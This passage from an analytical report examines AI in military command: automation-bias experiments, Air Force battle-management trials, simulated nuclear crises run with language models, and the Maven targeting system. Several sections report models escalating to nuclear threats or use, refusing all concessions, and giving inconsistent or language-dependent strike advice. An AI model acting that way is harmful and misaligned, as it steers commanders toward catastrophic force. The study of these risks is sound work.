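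Russia had made no comparable public pledge when Biden and Xi met. It inherited a launch-on-warning posture from the Soviet Union, which also developed a system called Perimeter in the 1980s. If nuclear weapons exploded on Soviet territory and contact with the leadership was lost, a few officers in a bunker could launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to the missiles. Perimeter left the decision to these officers, but they would have known little more than that those conditions had apparently been met. One argument for the system was that a leader who is confident that retaliation will follow even if the leadership dies has less reason to launch on warning.

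### Whether AI could provide more time

Better technology has lengthened warning times before. The radars of the early 1960s gave about 15 minutes of warning, and the infrared satellites that followed gave 25 to 30. AI could save more time in assessing a warning than in detecting a launch, which satellites already do almost at once. In 1979 officers saw contradictions within a minute but needed several more minutes to resolve them. Software that compared every display with the raw sensor readings might list such contradictions in seconds. It could also filter out more of the harmless heat sources that led to thousands of conferences.

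Amoroso and colleagues doubt that this would leave leaders with more time, because officers would have to check the software's answer. A high score in testing does not guarantee that a particular alarm is correct. AI systems can also make errors that a person would easily avoid, and their reasoning is often hard to follow. These objections are strong against software that judges whether an attack is real, but weaker against software that points out a silent radar, because the officer can look at the radar. Designers would have to keep the raw readings visible, since officers used them to find the errors in 1979 and 1980.

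AI could also look for signs that an enemy is preparing to launch, which might add hours of warning instead of minutes. But an exercise can look like the start of a war. From 1981 the "main objective" of the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, was not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike, and in 1983 Soviet officials feared that NATO exercises were a cover for one. AI that searches more thoroughly might find more of these false signs. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) warns that AI could overwhelm leaders with information and speed up escalation.

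Leaders may not use the extra minutes to think, either. In the late 1970s, after satellites lengthened the warning time, American planners added launching under attack to their war plans. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, believed this weakened older safeguards, such as confirming that an attack was in progress. Giving up launch on warning would provide far more time than faster software could, because a president could wait to see whether any warheads landed. Supporters of launch on warning reply that giving it up might make an enemy more tempted to strike the silos first.

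## Experiments on how people use machine advice

Accident inquiries and records of false alarms describe how a few people reacted to a machine in unusual circumstances. In an experiment, researchers can give hundreds of people the same wrong advice and count how many follow it. Psychologists first ran such experiments with aircraft cockpits in mind, and researchers have recently run them with future army officers.

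### Errors of commission and omission

Automation bias leads people into two kinds of error. They make an error of commission when they follow wrong advice. For example, a targeting officer might approve a strike on a bus depot because the software labels it a barracks. They make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the machine did not point it out. The same officer might overlook a clinic next door because no warning appeared. The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, in which people reject correct advice. Some researchers interpret the Flight 655 accident as an example of algorithm aversion.

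*Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on bias in hiring software, quotes an early definition of automation bias by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues: the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In a cockpit, that means trusting the alarm instead of looking at the instruments. Mosier, Linda Skitka and Mark Burdick tested the idea in a simulated flying task in 1999. When a reliable but imperfect computer aid failed to announce events, people using it missed more of them than people working without one. Some also followed the aid's directions when accurate gauges contradicted it.

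Reliable machines make people less watchful. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more errors of over-reliance when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. People who often catch a machine's mistakes have a reason to keep checking it. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch an error when the system is generally reliable, they are handling several tasks at once and they are near the end of a shift. A targeting office in a long air campaign could easily meet all three conditions.

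More accurate software can bring a command closer to de facto delegation, even when it reduces mistaken decisions. Suppose one system gets 100 of every 1,000 files wrong and officers catch 80 of the mistakes, so 20 get through. A better system gets only 20 wrong, but officers trust it more and catch just 6, so 14 get through. The officers now correct 6 files instead of 80, so the software's output settles more of the decisions. An army should not choose worse software for this reason, because the better system still leads to fewer mistaken decisions.

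In the medical study *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, correct advice from prescribing software reduced participants' errors by 58.8 percent, while incorrect advice increased them by 86.6 percent. Participants also missed 28.7 percent more errors when the software failed to warn them than when they had no software. This increase occurred in both simple and complex tasks. If every prescription carried the same risk, these figures imply that the software would reduce errors overall as long as it was wrong in fewer than about 40 percent of cases.

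Expertise only partly protects people from following wrong machine advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists did a version of their normal work, rating 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80 percent to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82 percent to 46 percent among very experienced ones. There was no real AI, and the suggestions were wrong unusually often, so the results don't give an error rate for real hospitals.

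### Identifying aircraft with an adviser

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's and practiced five times with feedback. They then judged ten more images, with 7 or 10 seconds for each.

After most of a participant's answers, an adviser recommended an identification, and the participant could keep or change the answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. They also randomly varied whether the advice was correct.

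People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate was 25 percent among people with moderate knowledge and experience and 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand. In their account, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know more can judge when to check its advice.

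The curve is weaker evidence of bias than this suggests, because it counts every changed answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. It shows that people with a moderate background relied on AI most, but not that they relied on it too much. The curve is also uncertain at the expert end, because only 25 participants got both quiz questions about AI completely right. Two simpler results are probably more useful to an army. People changed their answers more often in the harder rounds, and less often if they had done well in practice.

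### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point took the same test. *What is Human in Judgment?* compares them with 702 people from the earlier sample who had attended university and were 25 or younger. The main comparison covers only AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice by comparing the wings and tail in the image with a guide.

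| Result in the easier rounds with AI advice | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Number of trials | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all trials | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Rejected correct advice, as a share of all trials | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| Estimated chance of following advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The 9.0 and 3.9 percent figures understate the bias because they are shares of all trials, and the advice was correct in about half of them. The last row gives the chance of following advice when it is wrong, which is what matters to a commander, adjusted for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. Cadets who received wrong advice followed it about one time in twelve. The sample was small, so the true rate could plausibly be from 4.4 to 12.1 percent, but even the top of that range is below the public's rate.

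The figures for rejecting correct advice are less trustworthy. According to the paper, they count only cases in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer. But if 702 people each did five easier rounds and received AI advice in about 45 percent of them, there would be about 1,580 trials with advice, which is almost exactly the number in the table. The count therefore appears to include trials in which the adviser agreed with the participant. If so, participants who were already right and kept their answer were counted as rejecting correct advice. These figures therefore give little support to the paper's conclusion that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups.

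The cadets' greater resistance to wrong advice is a firmer result, though its cause is unclear. West Point teaches cadets to work with AI, and they knew more about it than the public did. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the public leaned towards agreeing. But neither knowledge of AI nor attitudes towards it predicted who would follow wrong advice once the analysis controlled for which group a person belonged to.

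Cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77 percent of the practice images right, while the public got 52 percent, about what guessing between friend and enemy would give. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. But practice scores did not predict errors in the analysis, so skill may not explain the gap. Selection or motivation could explain it, as could training.

### How far the result applies to a headquarters

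Two features of the test probably made bias rarer than it would be in a command. First, the adviser was right only about half the time, and some participants may have noticed this, although nobody told them. A system in service should be right far more often, and the monitoring research suggests that its users would check it less. Second, participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, and the screen then reminded them of that answer. An officer reviewing a nomination normally sees the software's answer first.

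The design could not measure errors of omission, because participants could correct an answer only after receiving advice. The test took about 12 minutes, so it did not reproduce fatigue or hours of routine approvals. No superior was waiting for the answer, and no one would die if it was wrong. Cadets received a bonus worth 0.1 percent of their course points for taking part. They are not yet officers, and the researchers want to repeat the test with sergeants and mid-career officers.

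The public took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets. AI chatbots became common in between, so some of the difference between the groups may be due to the timing. The researchers reply that the images require no knowledge of technology and that the average person's understanding of AI has changed little.

Even a low error rate can matter when a command makes many decisions. Suppose officers review 1,000 nominations a day, of which 20 are wrong, and follow the wrong ones as often as the cadets did. They would follow about 1.7 wrong nominations on an average day, or 50 in a month. If the errors are independent, the chance of following at least one on a given day is about 82 percent. At the public's rate, the monthly total would be 109.

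The earlier calculation of review times assumed that hurried reviewers would miss half the errors and let through 300 a month. The cadets did much better than that with only seconds for each image. But they had to compare a few features of an aircraft with a guide, while a target file can contain intercepts, images and an estimate of civilian harm that nobody can check at a glance.

Testing people individually also misses the influence of their organization. The researchers behind the cadet study acknowledge that standing procedures could instruct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, even if each officer would have judged well alone. Institutions can make this mistake even without time pressure. Kahn and colleagues describe how managers at the British Post Office relied on faulty accounting software, preferring to believe that hundreds of the people who ran its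 branches were thieves. The scandal led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 of them.

### What senior officers say they trust

Researchers studying more senior officers have mostly asked for their opinions. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about using AI in strategic decisions, such as whether to use force abroad. The survey was a conjoint experiment, in which respondents judge hypothetical systems with randomly varied features so that the researcher can estimate each feature's effect. According to the Modern War Institute's *Trust but verify*, Lushenko varied nine attributes, covering how a force uses the AI, the results and the oversight.

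In *Trust but verify*, a summary for the Brookings Institution, Lushenko (2024) reported that service members generally questioned the merits of working with AI in a hypothetical war against a major power. Officers trusted AI more when its purpose was not lethal, when it was precise, when a human kept some control and when there was international oversight. They weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against the success of the mission. Lushenko presents this as evidence against earlier claims that service members defer to machines uncritically.

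These answers show that officers do not believe in deferring to machines, but the same officers might act differently in front of a screen late in a shift. Lushenko defines trust as the decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably, and accepts that this trust may be overreliance. Officers may also adopt a system because their colleagues and superiors use it, in which case their private doubts would have little effect.

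### The Air Force's battle-management trials

Since 2025, the US Air Force has run a series of trials called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), in which serving battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during combat, use working software. Most published results come from official accounts by Deb Henley of the 505th Command and Control Wing's public affairs office. The Air Force wants to adopt such tools, so the figures may be selective.

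Henley's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (2025) describes the first trial, in which software suggested which actions were possible and permissible against, or in support of, something on the battlefield. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) describes the second, in which software chose weapons for targets. The third required complete courses of action, meaning plans that also cover matters such as fuel, timing and supporting aircraft, and Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* gives its results.

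| Trial | Task | Reported speed | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Suggest possible actions | Decisions seven times faster with software | Three times as many valid solutions; error rate similar to humans' |
| Summer 2025 | Match weapons to targets | Under 10 seconds, against 16 minutes for a human | Accuracy similar to humans'; one tool 70% valid before an adjustment |
| September 2025 | Generate courses of action | Under 1 minute, against about 19 minutes for humans | Best tool 97% viable, humans 48% |
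| May 2026 | All three tasks in sequence | One team did five or six assignments in the time of one | No figure published |
| July 2026 | Ambiguous problems with no perfect answer | No figure published | No figure published |

The September trial is the best evidence that software could improve military planning. More than half of the human plans were not viable, so critics cannot assume a staff working by hand would have done better. But the conditions favored the machines. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports several caveats from Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project. The organizers deliberately stressed the participants and gave them problems outside their normal training. One participant was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everybody received about 20 pages of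 documents, but the developers of the best tool had cleaned the data and rewritten the text so that their software could use it. None of the tools was ready for operations.

The 97 percent figure is also for the best of several tools, while the 48 percent figure is for all the human plans together. In the April trial, participants worked first without software and then with it on a similar scenario, so some of their improvement may have come from practice.

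In the second trial, people still needed to check the AI's plans. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Major General Robert Claude said that some were not viable, including proposals to use infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. A person reading 6,000 solutions in an hour would have 0.6 seconds for each, so software would have to choose which ones to display.

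The official accounts omit how often participants accepted an unviable plan, which would be much better evidence about human judgment than the software's speed. Henley writes that trust in the tools rose steadily during the September trial. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, described some of the output as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. An officer who treats the software's plan as a draft is still exercising judgment. But the trial was short, and an officer who has seen hundreds of good drafts may read the next one less carefully.

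Errors can also accumulate when one tool passes its output to another. Henley describes in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* how the May 2026 trial linked all three tasks. If each step is valid 97 percent of the time and nobody corrects any errors, all three are valid 91 percent of the time. The Air Force's model of planning has 13 steps, one of which is generating courses of action. If every step had the same 97 percent validity, 67 percent of plans would be free of errors after all 13. These figures are illustrative, since the errors may not be independent and later steps may catch some of them.

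The time savings reported in May came from one captain, who said his team had previously needed 50 minutes to an hour for one assignment. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund said that the analysis was still under way but that early trends showed much faster decisions. Henley said in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that the July trial moved towards problems in which participants had to weigh trade-offs. Such problems are closer to what commanders do and harder to score as valid or invalid.

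### Which remedies worked in tests

The clearest evidence concerns the design of the display. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make users engage critically with the software's output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or take too much effort to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. An explanation of why the software chose a target may therefore reassure a reviewer without helping them find a mistake.

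More prominent warnings have a poor record outside the laboratory. Kahn and colleagues report that the driver in the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. In 2023 Tesla added more visible alerts and stricter checks to two million cars without training drivers. American regulators opened a new investigation the following year, and the effect of the changes was still unclear.

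Telling users how well a system has done in tests looks more promising, at least with trained people. Cadets changed their answers more often when the adviser was described as well tested, and whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference to them. The matched members of the public made no clear distinction. However, the adviser described as well tested was no more accurate than the other one, so the experiment showed that cadets pay attention to such information but did not show that it led them to better answers.

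Evidence on training is mostly indirect. Experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than beginners, and the cadets resisted them better than the public, but researchers did not randomly assign people to training in either case. The Navy's experiments after the Flight 655 accident found that training in critical thinking improved performance in simulated air defense, but they were not designed to measure automation bias. The finding about variable accuracy suggests that instructors could also use software that makes frequent mistakes, so that officers get used to finding them.

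Major General Luke Cropsey, who ran the Air Force's command-and-control programs, proposed limiting AI to narrow tasks at first, because operators would still have "a fairly good intuition" about what the results should look like. They could spot a mistake like the plan to use infrared weapons in cloud. Limiting AI to narrow tasks would help less with omissions, since a narrow tool's output can also look right when something is missing. Officers would be more likely to notice a clinic that the software missed if they examined the raw image before seeing any recommendation. The cadets worked in that order, but so did everyone else in the experiment, so the experiment could not measure how much the order helped.

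## Simulated crises with language models as advisers

Military staffs have begun to ask language models, the software behind chatbots, questions such as how to respond to a blockade. These questions have no known correct answer, whereas researchers could mark the West Point cadets' answers because every image showed either a friendly aircraft or an enemy one. Players in US Army War College wargames have used a system that runs on GPT-4o, and American commands have used Claude within the Maven Smart System.

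A model that tends to recommend force can affect the decision even when the commander chooses freely. Suppose a commander with no strong preference is equally likely to pick any of three listed options. If one is a strike and the other two are peaceful, the chance of a strike is one in three. If the model replaces a peaceful option with a second kind of strike, the chance rises to two in three. In *Play to prevent*, Rautenbach (2025) argues that such subtle influences may have greater strategic consequences than fully autonomous systems. Researchers have often measured what models recommend in a crisis, but rarely how people use the recommendations.

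### The studies of 2024

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had language models run eight imaginary nations. The game lasted 14 simulated days and offered 27 possible actions, according to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025). The five models included GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 Chat and GPT-4-Base, and all five escalated to some degree. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* reports that peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones, and that violent or nuclear actions were rare.

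GPT-4-Base escalated most. According to a Stanford HAI policy brief, it was the only model without reinforcement learning from human feedback, a part of ordinary chatbots' safety training in which people's ratings of answers steer a model's behavior.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The published version counts 107 experts, and another version counts 214. Models and experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. On the others, the results depended on which model the researchers used and whether it wrote out a discussion between the players or only listed a team's actions. Developers have since replaced the models tested.

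### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each model met each rival six times and a copy of itself once. Every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5 to 15 percent risk of an accident that made them more extreme, and the opponent could not tell that it was an accident.

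At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use or higher in 95 percent of the games, and strategic nuclear threats or higher in 76 percent. A side went to all-out nuclear war three times, twice because of an accident. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when losing.

A game could pass the tactical threshold and count toward the 95 percent on a threat alone, because Payne's scale ranks a threat of strategic attack above the actual use of tactical weapons. In one game, Claude described such a threat as "staying below actual nuclear use". The 95 percent is also a share of games, rather than of decisions. An average game lasted about 16 turns, or 32 choices. If each choice had an independent 9 percent chance of passing the threshold, 95 percent of games would pass it at least once.

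The rules also rewarded escalation. Each turn, the side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead in territory won the game. Nuclear combat wore down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths did not count against the winner.

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior most. Without a deadline, it passed the tactical threshold 17 percent of the time and lost every game against another model. With one, it passed the threshold every time and won 75 percent of its games. Payne suggests that training on human feedback made the model reluctant to escalate, but that the prospect of certain defeat overcame this reluctance. The deadline games also had different scenarios, such as a regime fighting for survival, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

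The models in these games played leaders, a role Payne does not expect governments to give them. In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), he said that nobody is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos, but that models are already "advising and shaping the discussion of human strategists".

### Asking for a recommendation

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, came closer to testing models as advisers by asking eight of them to recommend a course of action to a named country. The options in the 76 crisis scenarios were no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat and nuclear use. The share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats, and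 no model recommended using nuclear weapons in more than 2 percent of its answers.

The researchers then added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. This raised the rate of nuclear recommendations by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but had no significant effect on the other five models. Changing which country the models advised had a larger effect, with an average rate of 31 percent for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States. Some of this difference may reflect the countries' real nuclear doctrines.

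An earlier test of older models, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), found nearly the opposite pattern in general foreign policy. Those models often recommended less escalation to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. Both the models and the questions differed between the tests, so the cause of the reversal is unclear. Still, a command could not safely assume that a bias measured in one model would favor the same countries in its successor.

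The models' answers were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, with the options in random order, and got five identical answers to only 43 percent of the crisis questions. In 24 percent of cases, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, an officer who asks five times has a 67 percent chance of seeing that advice at least once. A staff that kept asking could probably get a recommendation for the option it already preferred.

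In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) tested how much a model's advice depends on the language the prompt is written in. Nine models advised a country in the last round of a game against an opponent without nuclear weapons. A nuclear launch guaranteed victory, and the prompt did not mention civilians. In one version, the country was going to win anyway, so a launch gained it almost nothing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still recommended launching in 40 percent of English runs, but never in Japanese. GPT-5.2 recommended launching in all English runs and 97 percent of Japanese ones.

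In another test, Touchent kept the English prompt but added an instruction to write the analysis in a particular language, which a staff officer could easily regard as a formality. Claude Sonnet recommended a launch 93 percent of the time when it had to reason in English and 37 percent of the time in Japanese.

GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 studies above, so its results show how much depends on the test.

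| Test | GPT-5.2's result |
|---|---|
| Payne, games without a deadline | Reached the level of tactical nuclear use or higher in 17% of games |
| Payne, games with a deadline | Reached that level in 100% of games |
| Touchent, already winning and safe from retaliation | Recommended a launch in 100% of English answers |
| Jensen and colleagues, 76 crisis scenarios | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers |

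The tests do not measure exactly the same thing, since a model has many chances to escalate in a game but only one when answering a single question. Even allowing for that difference, no single rate could describe how GPT-5.2 would advise a real commander. Newer models have since replaced it and would need their own tests.

### Three explanations for the escalation

Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who both use wargames in their research, blame the text that models learn from. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), they observe that books on nuclear strategy contain a great deal about threats and resolve but little about how to accept defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and express their doubts in private. A model trained on public documents would therefore learn mostly from the threats.

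League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect instead that the design of the games causes the escalation. They gave models a border dispute between two nuclear powers, let them set their own goals and allowed any move the models could describe. The two sides avoided war, even after League and Dawson gave one of them extra tactical nuclear weapons. When they told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they accept that they cannot yet distinguish their explanation from the others. They propose a few hundred runs of one model, varying whether it has an assigned goal and whether it picks its moves from a menu.

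Payne's explanation, which concerns training on human feedback, is compatible with both. An assigned goal could bring out habits a model learned from strategic texts, and later training could weaken those habits without removing them. If League and Dawson are right, their finding is only partly reassuring, because military planning starts with an assigned goal, and a staff would routinely give the model the commander's objectives.

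Staffs could also word prompts to encourage restraint. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated a dispute over the sovereignty of Greenland and found that prompts appealing to norms strongly reduced escalation. But if wording can make a model more cautious, a commander who reads its advice needs to know what the staff wrote in the prompt.

### What people did with the advice

Panda and Reddie argue that games between models provide evidence about models, not about people. The few studies of people who received AI advice are small. The most informative is an undergraduate thesis, summarized by its author in *AI-nuclear integration*. In it, 113 people, most without relevant expertise, responded to five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. They had one minute and 45 seconds for each crisis, and after each of the first four they learned whether North Korea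 had really launched.

In the fifth crisis, 25 warning indicators suggested a low risk. Some participants also saw a report, written by the researcher but presented as coming from an AI system, that put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67 percent and recommended striking first. Among participants for whom the system had always been reliable, 31.4 percent launched a nuclear strike, compared with 9.1 percent of those who had seen it make one obvious mistake and 8.8 percent of those who had no AI.

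Most people rejected the bad advice, but it more than tripled the rate of launches. The groups were small, and the percentages imply 11 launches among 35 people, 3 among 34 and 4 among 44. No group received the same report from a human analyst, so participants may have deferred to it because it seemed expert, not because it came from a machine. The result still supports training that lets officers see a system fail.

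The thesis also ran the same crises with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in place of people. GPT-4 launched in none of ten runs without the AI report and in four of ten with it. A headquarters that uses one model to check another's warning may therefore not get an independent assessment.

*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a July 2025 game at the Army War College in which a team of military players asked GPT-4o for a plan. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The players noticed this after thirty minutes, but one still argued that "The machine said it was okay", and they nearly lost the game because of the delay.

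Earlier that month, a class of Army strategists had to propose a response to a Chinese cyberattack, and their final proposal was far less aggressive than the model's first recommendation. The two cases suggest opposite conclusions, and Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. Neither exercise had a comparison group without the software, so the strategists might have been even more cautious without it.

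### Models as critics of a plan

Jacquelyn Schneider, a co-author of both 2024 studies, told Tech Brew (2024) that a model could give people options or a second view of a situation, and so "becomes like a check". An Army staff used AI this way in a wargame described in Small Wars Journal (2026), and its result exposed a hidden assumption in their analysis. The staff reran the turn with weaker artillery, weaker air support and then both, and their remaining combat power fell to 65, 70 and 55 percent respectively. The exact figures may be wrong, but the exercise made the staff examine how much their plan depended on each kind of support.

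Models can also play the enemy. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) reports a game in which defense attachés from NATO countries faced an AI-run Russia in an Arctic crisis. A tendency to escalate does less harm in an opponent than in an adviser, because an unexpectedly aggressive opponent may help players find weaknesses in their plans. It could still mislead players who took the model's behavior as a forecast of Russia's.

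For RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay ran hundreds of simulations of possible wars, including one over Taiwan in 2030, to map how each might escalate. Nuclear use was usually limited and tended to come when a side was about to lose the conventional war. Exercises with human players led Keay to similar conclusions about when nuclear use was likely. But Keay had given the model lessons from wargames, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

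Running one model a thousand times shows precisely what that model tends to do and omit, but does not necessarily produce more ideas. In the cyberattack exercise, the students forgot to consider Taiwan, and the model did not mention it either. League and Dawson found that in their Napoleonic wargames the AI playing France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. Several different models, or a staff officer who works without any, would be more likely to supply an option that one model omits.

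Rautenbach proposes wargames simple enough for researchers to repeat dozens or hundreds of times, in which only some of the human teams receive AI advice. Comparing the teams' decisions would show how far a model's tendency to recommend force carries over to the people it advises. If a third set of teams received identical advice from a human officer, the researchers could also tell whether players defer more to a machine.

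## The Maven Smart System in American commands

American commands added a language model to their targeting software, the Maven Smart System, before anyone had run the repeated wargames that Rautenbach proposes. Maven grew out of a 2017 project to label drone video. By September 2026 it had more than 100,000 users, and a senior Pentagon official credited it with helping American forces strike 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days. Journalists and researchers have documented most of the steps in between, so Maven is a good case for checking whether anyone deliberately changed who makes command decisions.

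### From drone video to a permanent program

In April 2017, Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, created a team to bring machine learning into military operations and put Colonel Drew Cukor, a Marine intelligence officer, in charge. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), the project used computer vision, software that recognizes objects in images, to sort through drone footage and pick out possible militant hideouts, while people did everything else.

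American forces began using the algorithms in Iraq, Syria and Somalia that December. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the British monitoring group Airwars, describes their use in the 2019 raid by American special forces on the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance was focused on the compound, but the software detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men. A third, who lost an arm, said they were farm laborers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim. The commander chose to attack, but would probably never have faced that choice without the software.

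The biggest change of purpose came when Cukor's team moved from intelligence to artillery. The Army had first assigned an intelligence brigade to the project. Cukor wanted to connect intelligence more closely with operations, and found allies in the 18th Airborne Corps, a force that deploys at short notice. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) describes how the corps developed the Maven Smart System through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. General Michael Kurilla, who then commanded the corps, judged progress by how efficiently it could target, and left the developers free to change their plans every 90 days. The new direction took money and attention away from intelligence analysis, which caused friction. The change of purpose was deliberate, but the officers kept the Army's existing procedure for approving strikes.

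The corps's first experiment with the system, in August 2020, went poorly, but by 2022 Maven was central to its targeting. Google had left the project in 2018 after protests about its involvement, and the data company Palantir took over and built the display that combines drone, radar and satellite feeds. In February 2024 Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that Maven's algorithms had helped find targets for strikes in Iraq and Syria. Airwars calls this the first public statement of its kind about individual strikes. The Pentagon later admitted that the strikes had killed a civilian, whom Airwars identified as a 20-year-old student.

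In late 2024 the system gained Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. In March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a program of record, with a formal place in its plans and budget, by the end of September. Also in March, according to *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system* (Stenson, 2026), the Army announced that it would build Maven into its training and education.

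The number of Maven users grew from 20,000 in 2025 to about 50,000 in January 2026, then doubled after the war with Iran began. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, gave the latest figures at a conference in September. "Everybody wants this," he said, as quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

Officials decided to start the project, redirect it, add to it and make it permanent. In these accounts, none of these decisions formally changed who approves a strike. But at each step, more of the work before approval moved into the software.

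### From a detection to a strike order

The table combines Probasco's description of the corps's version with what Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference in March 2026.

| Step | What Maven does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Outlines possible targets in yellow, and friendly forces and no-strike zones in blue | Analysts review the highlighted images |
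| Choose | Gathers the reports on each site in one place | Staff remove unlawful targets and rank the rest |
| Match | Suggests the unit best placed to strike, its munitions and its direction of attack | Staff select a plan |
| Approve | Sends the request up the chain of command | A commander approves or refuses it |
| Order | Sends the target data and the order to the unit | The unit fires |
| Assess | Stores damage reports and can produce a new target list | Analysts judge the damage |

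The 2017 project covered only the first row. By 2026 the software had a part in all six, including the choice of action, although people still made decisions in each. Stanley said that a commander could go from identifying a target to acting on it "all from one system", and Klare notes that this takes only a few clicks. The number of clicks is a poor measure of control, since a commander may think for an hour before the last click.

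### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known claim about Maven is that it allowed 20 people to do the work of 2,000. It comes from Probasco, whose team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and attended one exercise. Probasco wrote that the corps, with roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, had matched the performance of the famously efficient time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

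This compares exercises with a war. The exercises began with simulations and ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets, which do not hide among civilians or shoot back. The two numbers may also not be comparable, because the 20 people worked in the cell itself, while the 2,000 seem to include the staff who supported it. Maven also had outside support. At least 21 companies helped to develop it, and some of their engineers sat beside the soldiers during exercises.

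It is also unclear in what respects the corps matched the larger staff. Probasco considered the details of a system in use unsuitable for publication, and gives no number of targets, time per target or error rate. The comparison therefore cannot show whether 20 people with Maven would catch as many mistakes as a larger staff. Some of the gain may have little to do with AI, because without Maven, Army artillery staffs did not have easy access to satellite images and passed requests along by hand.

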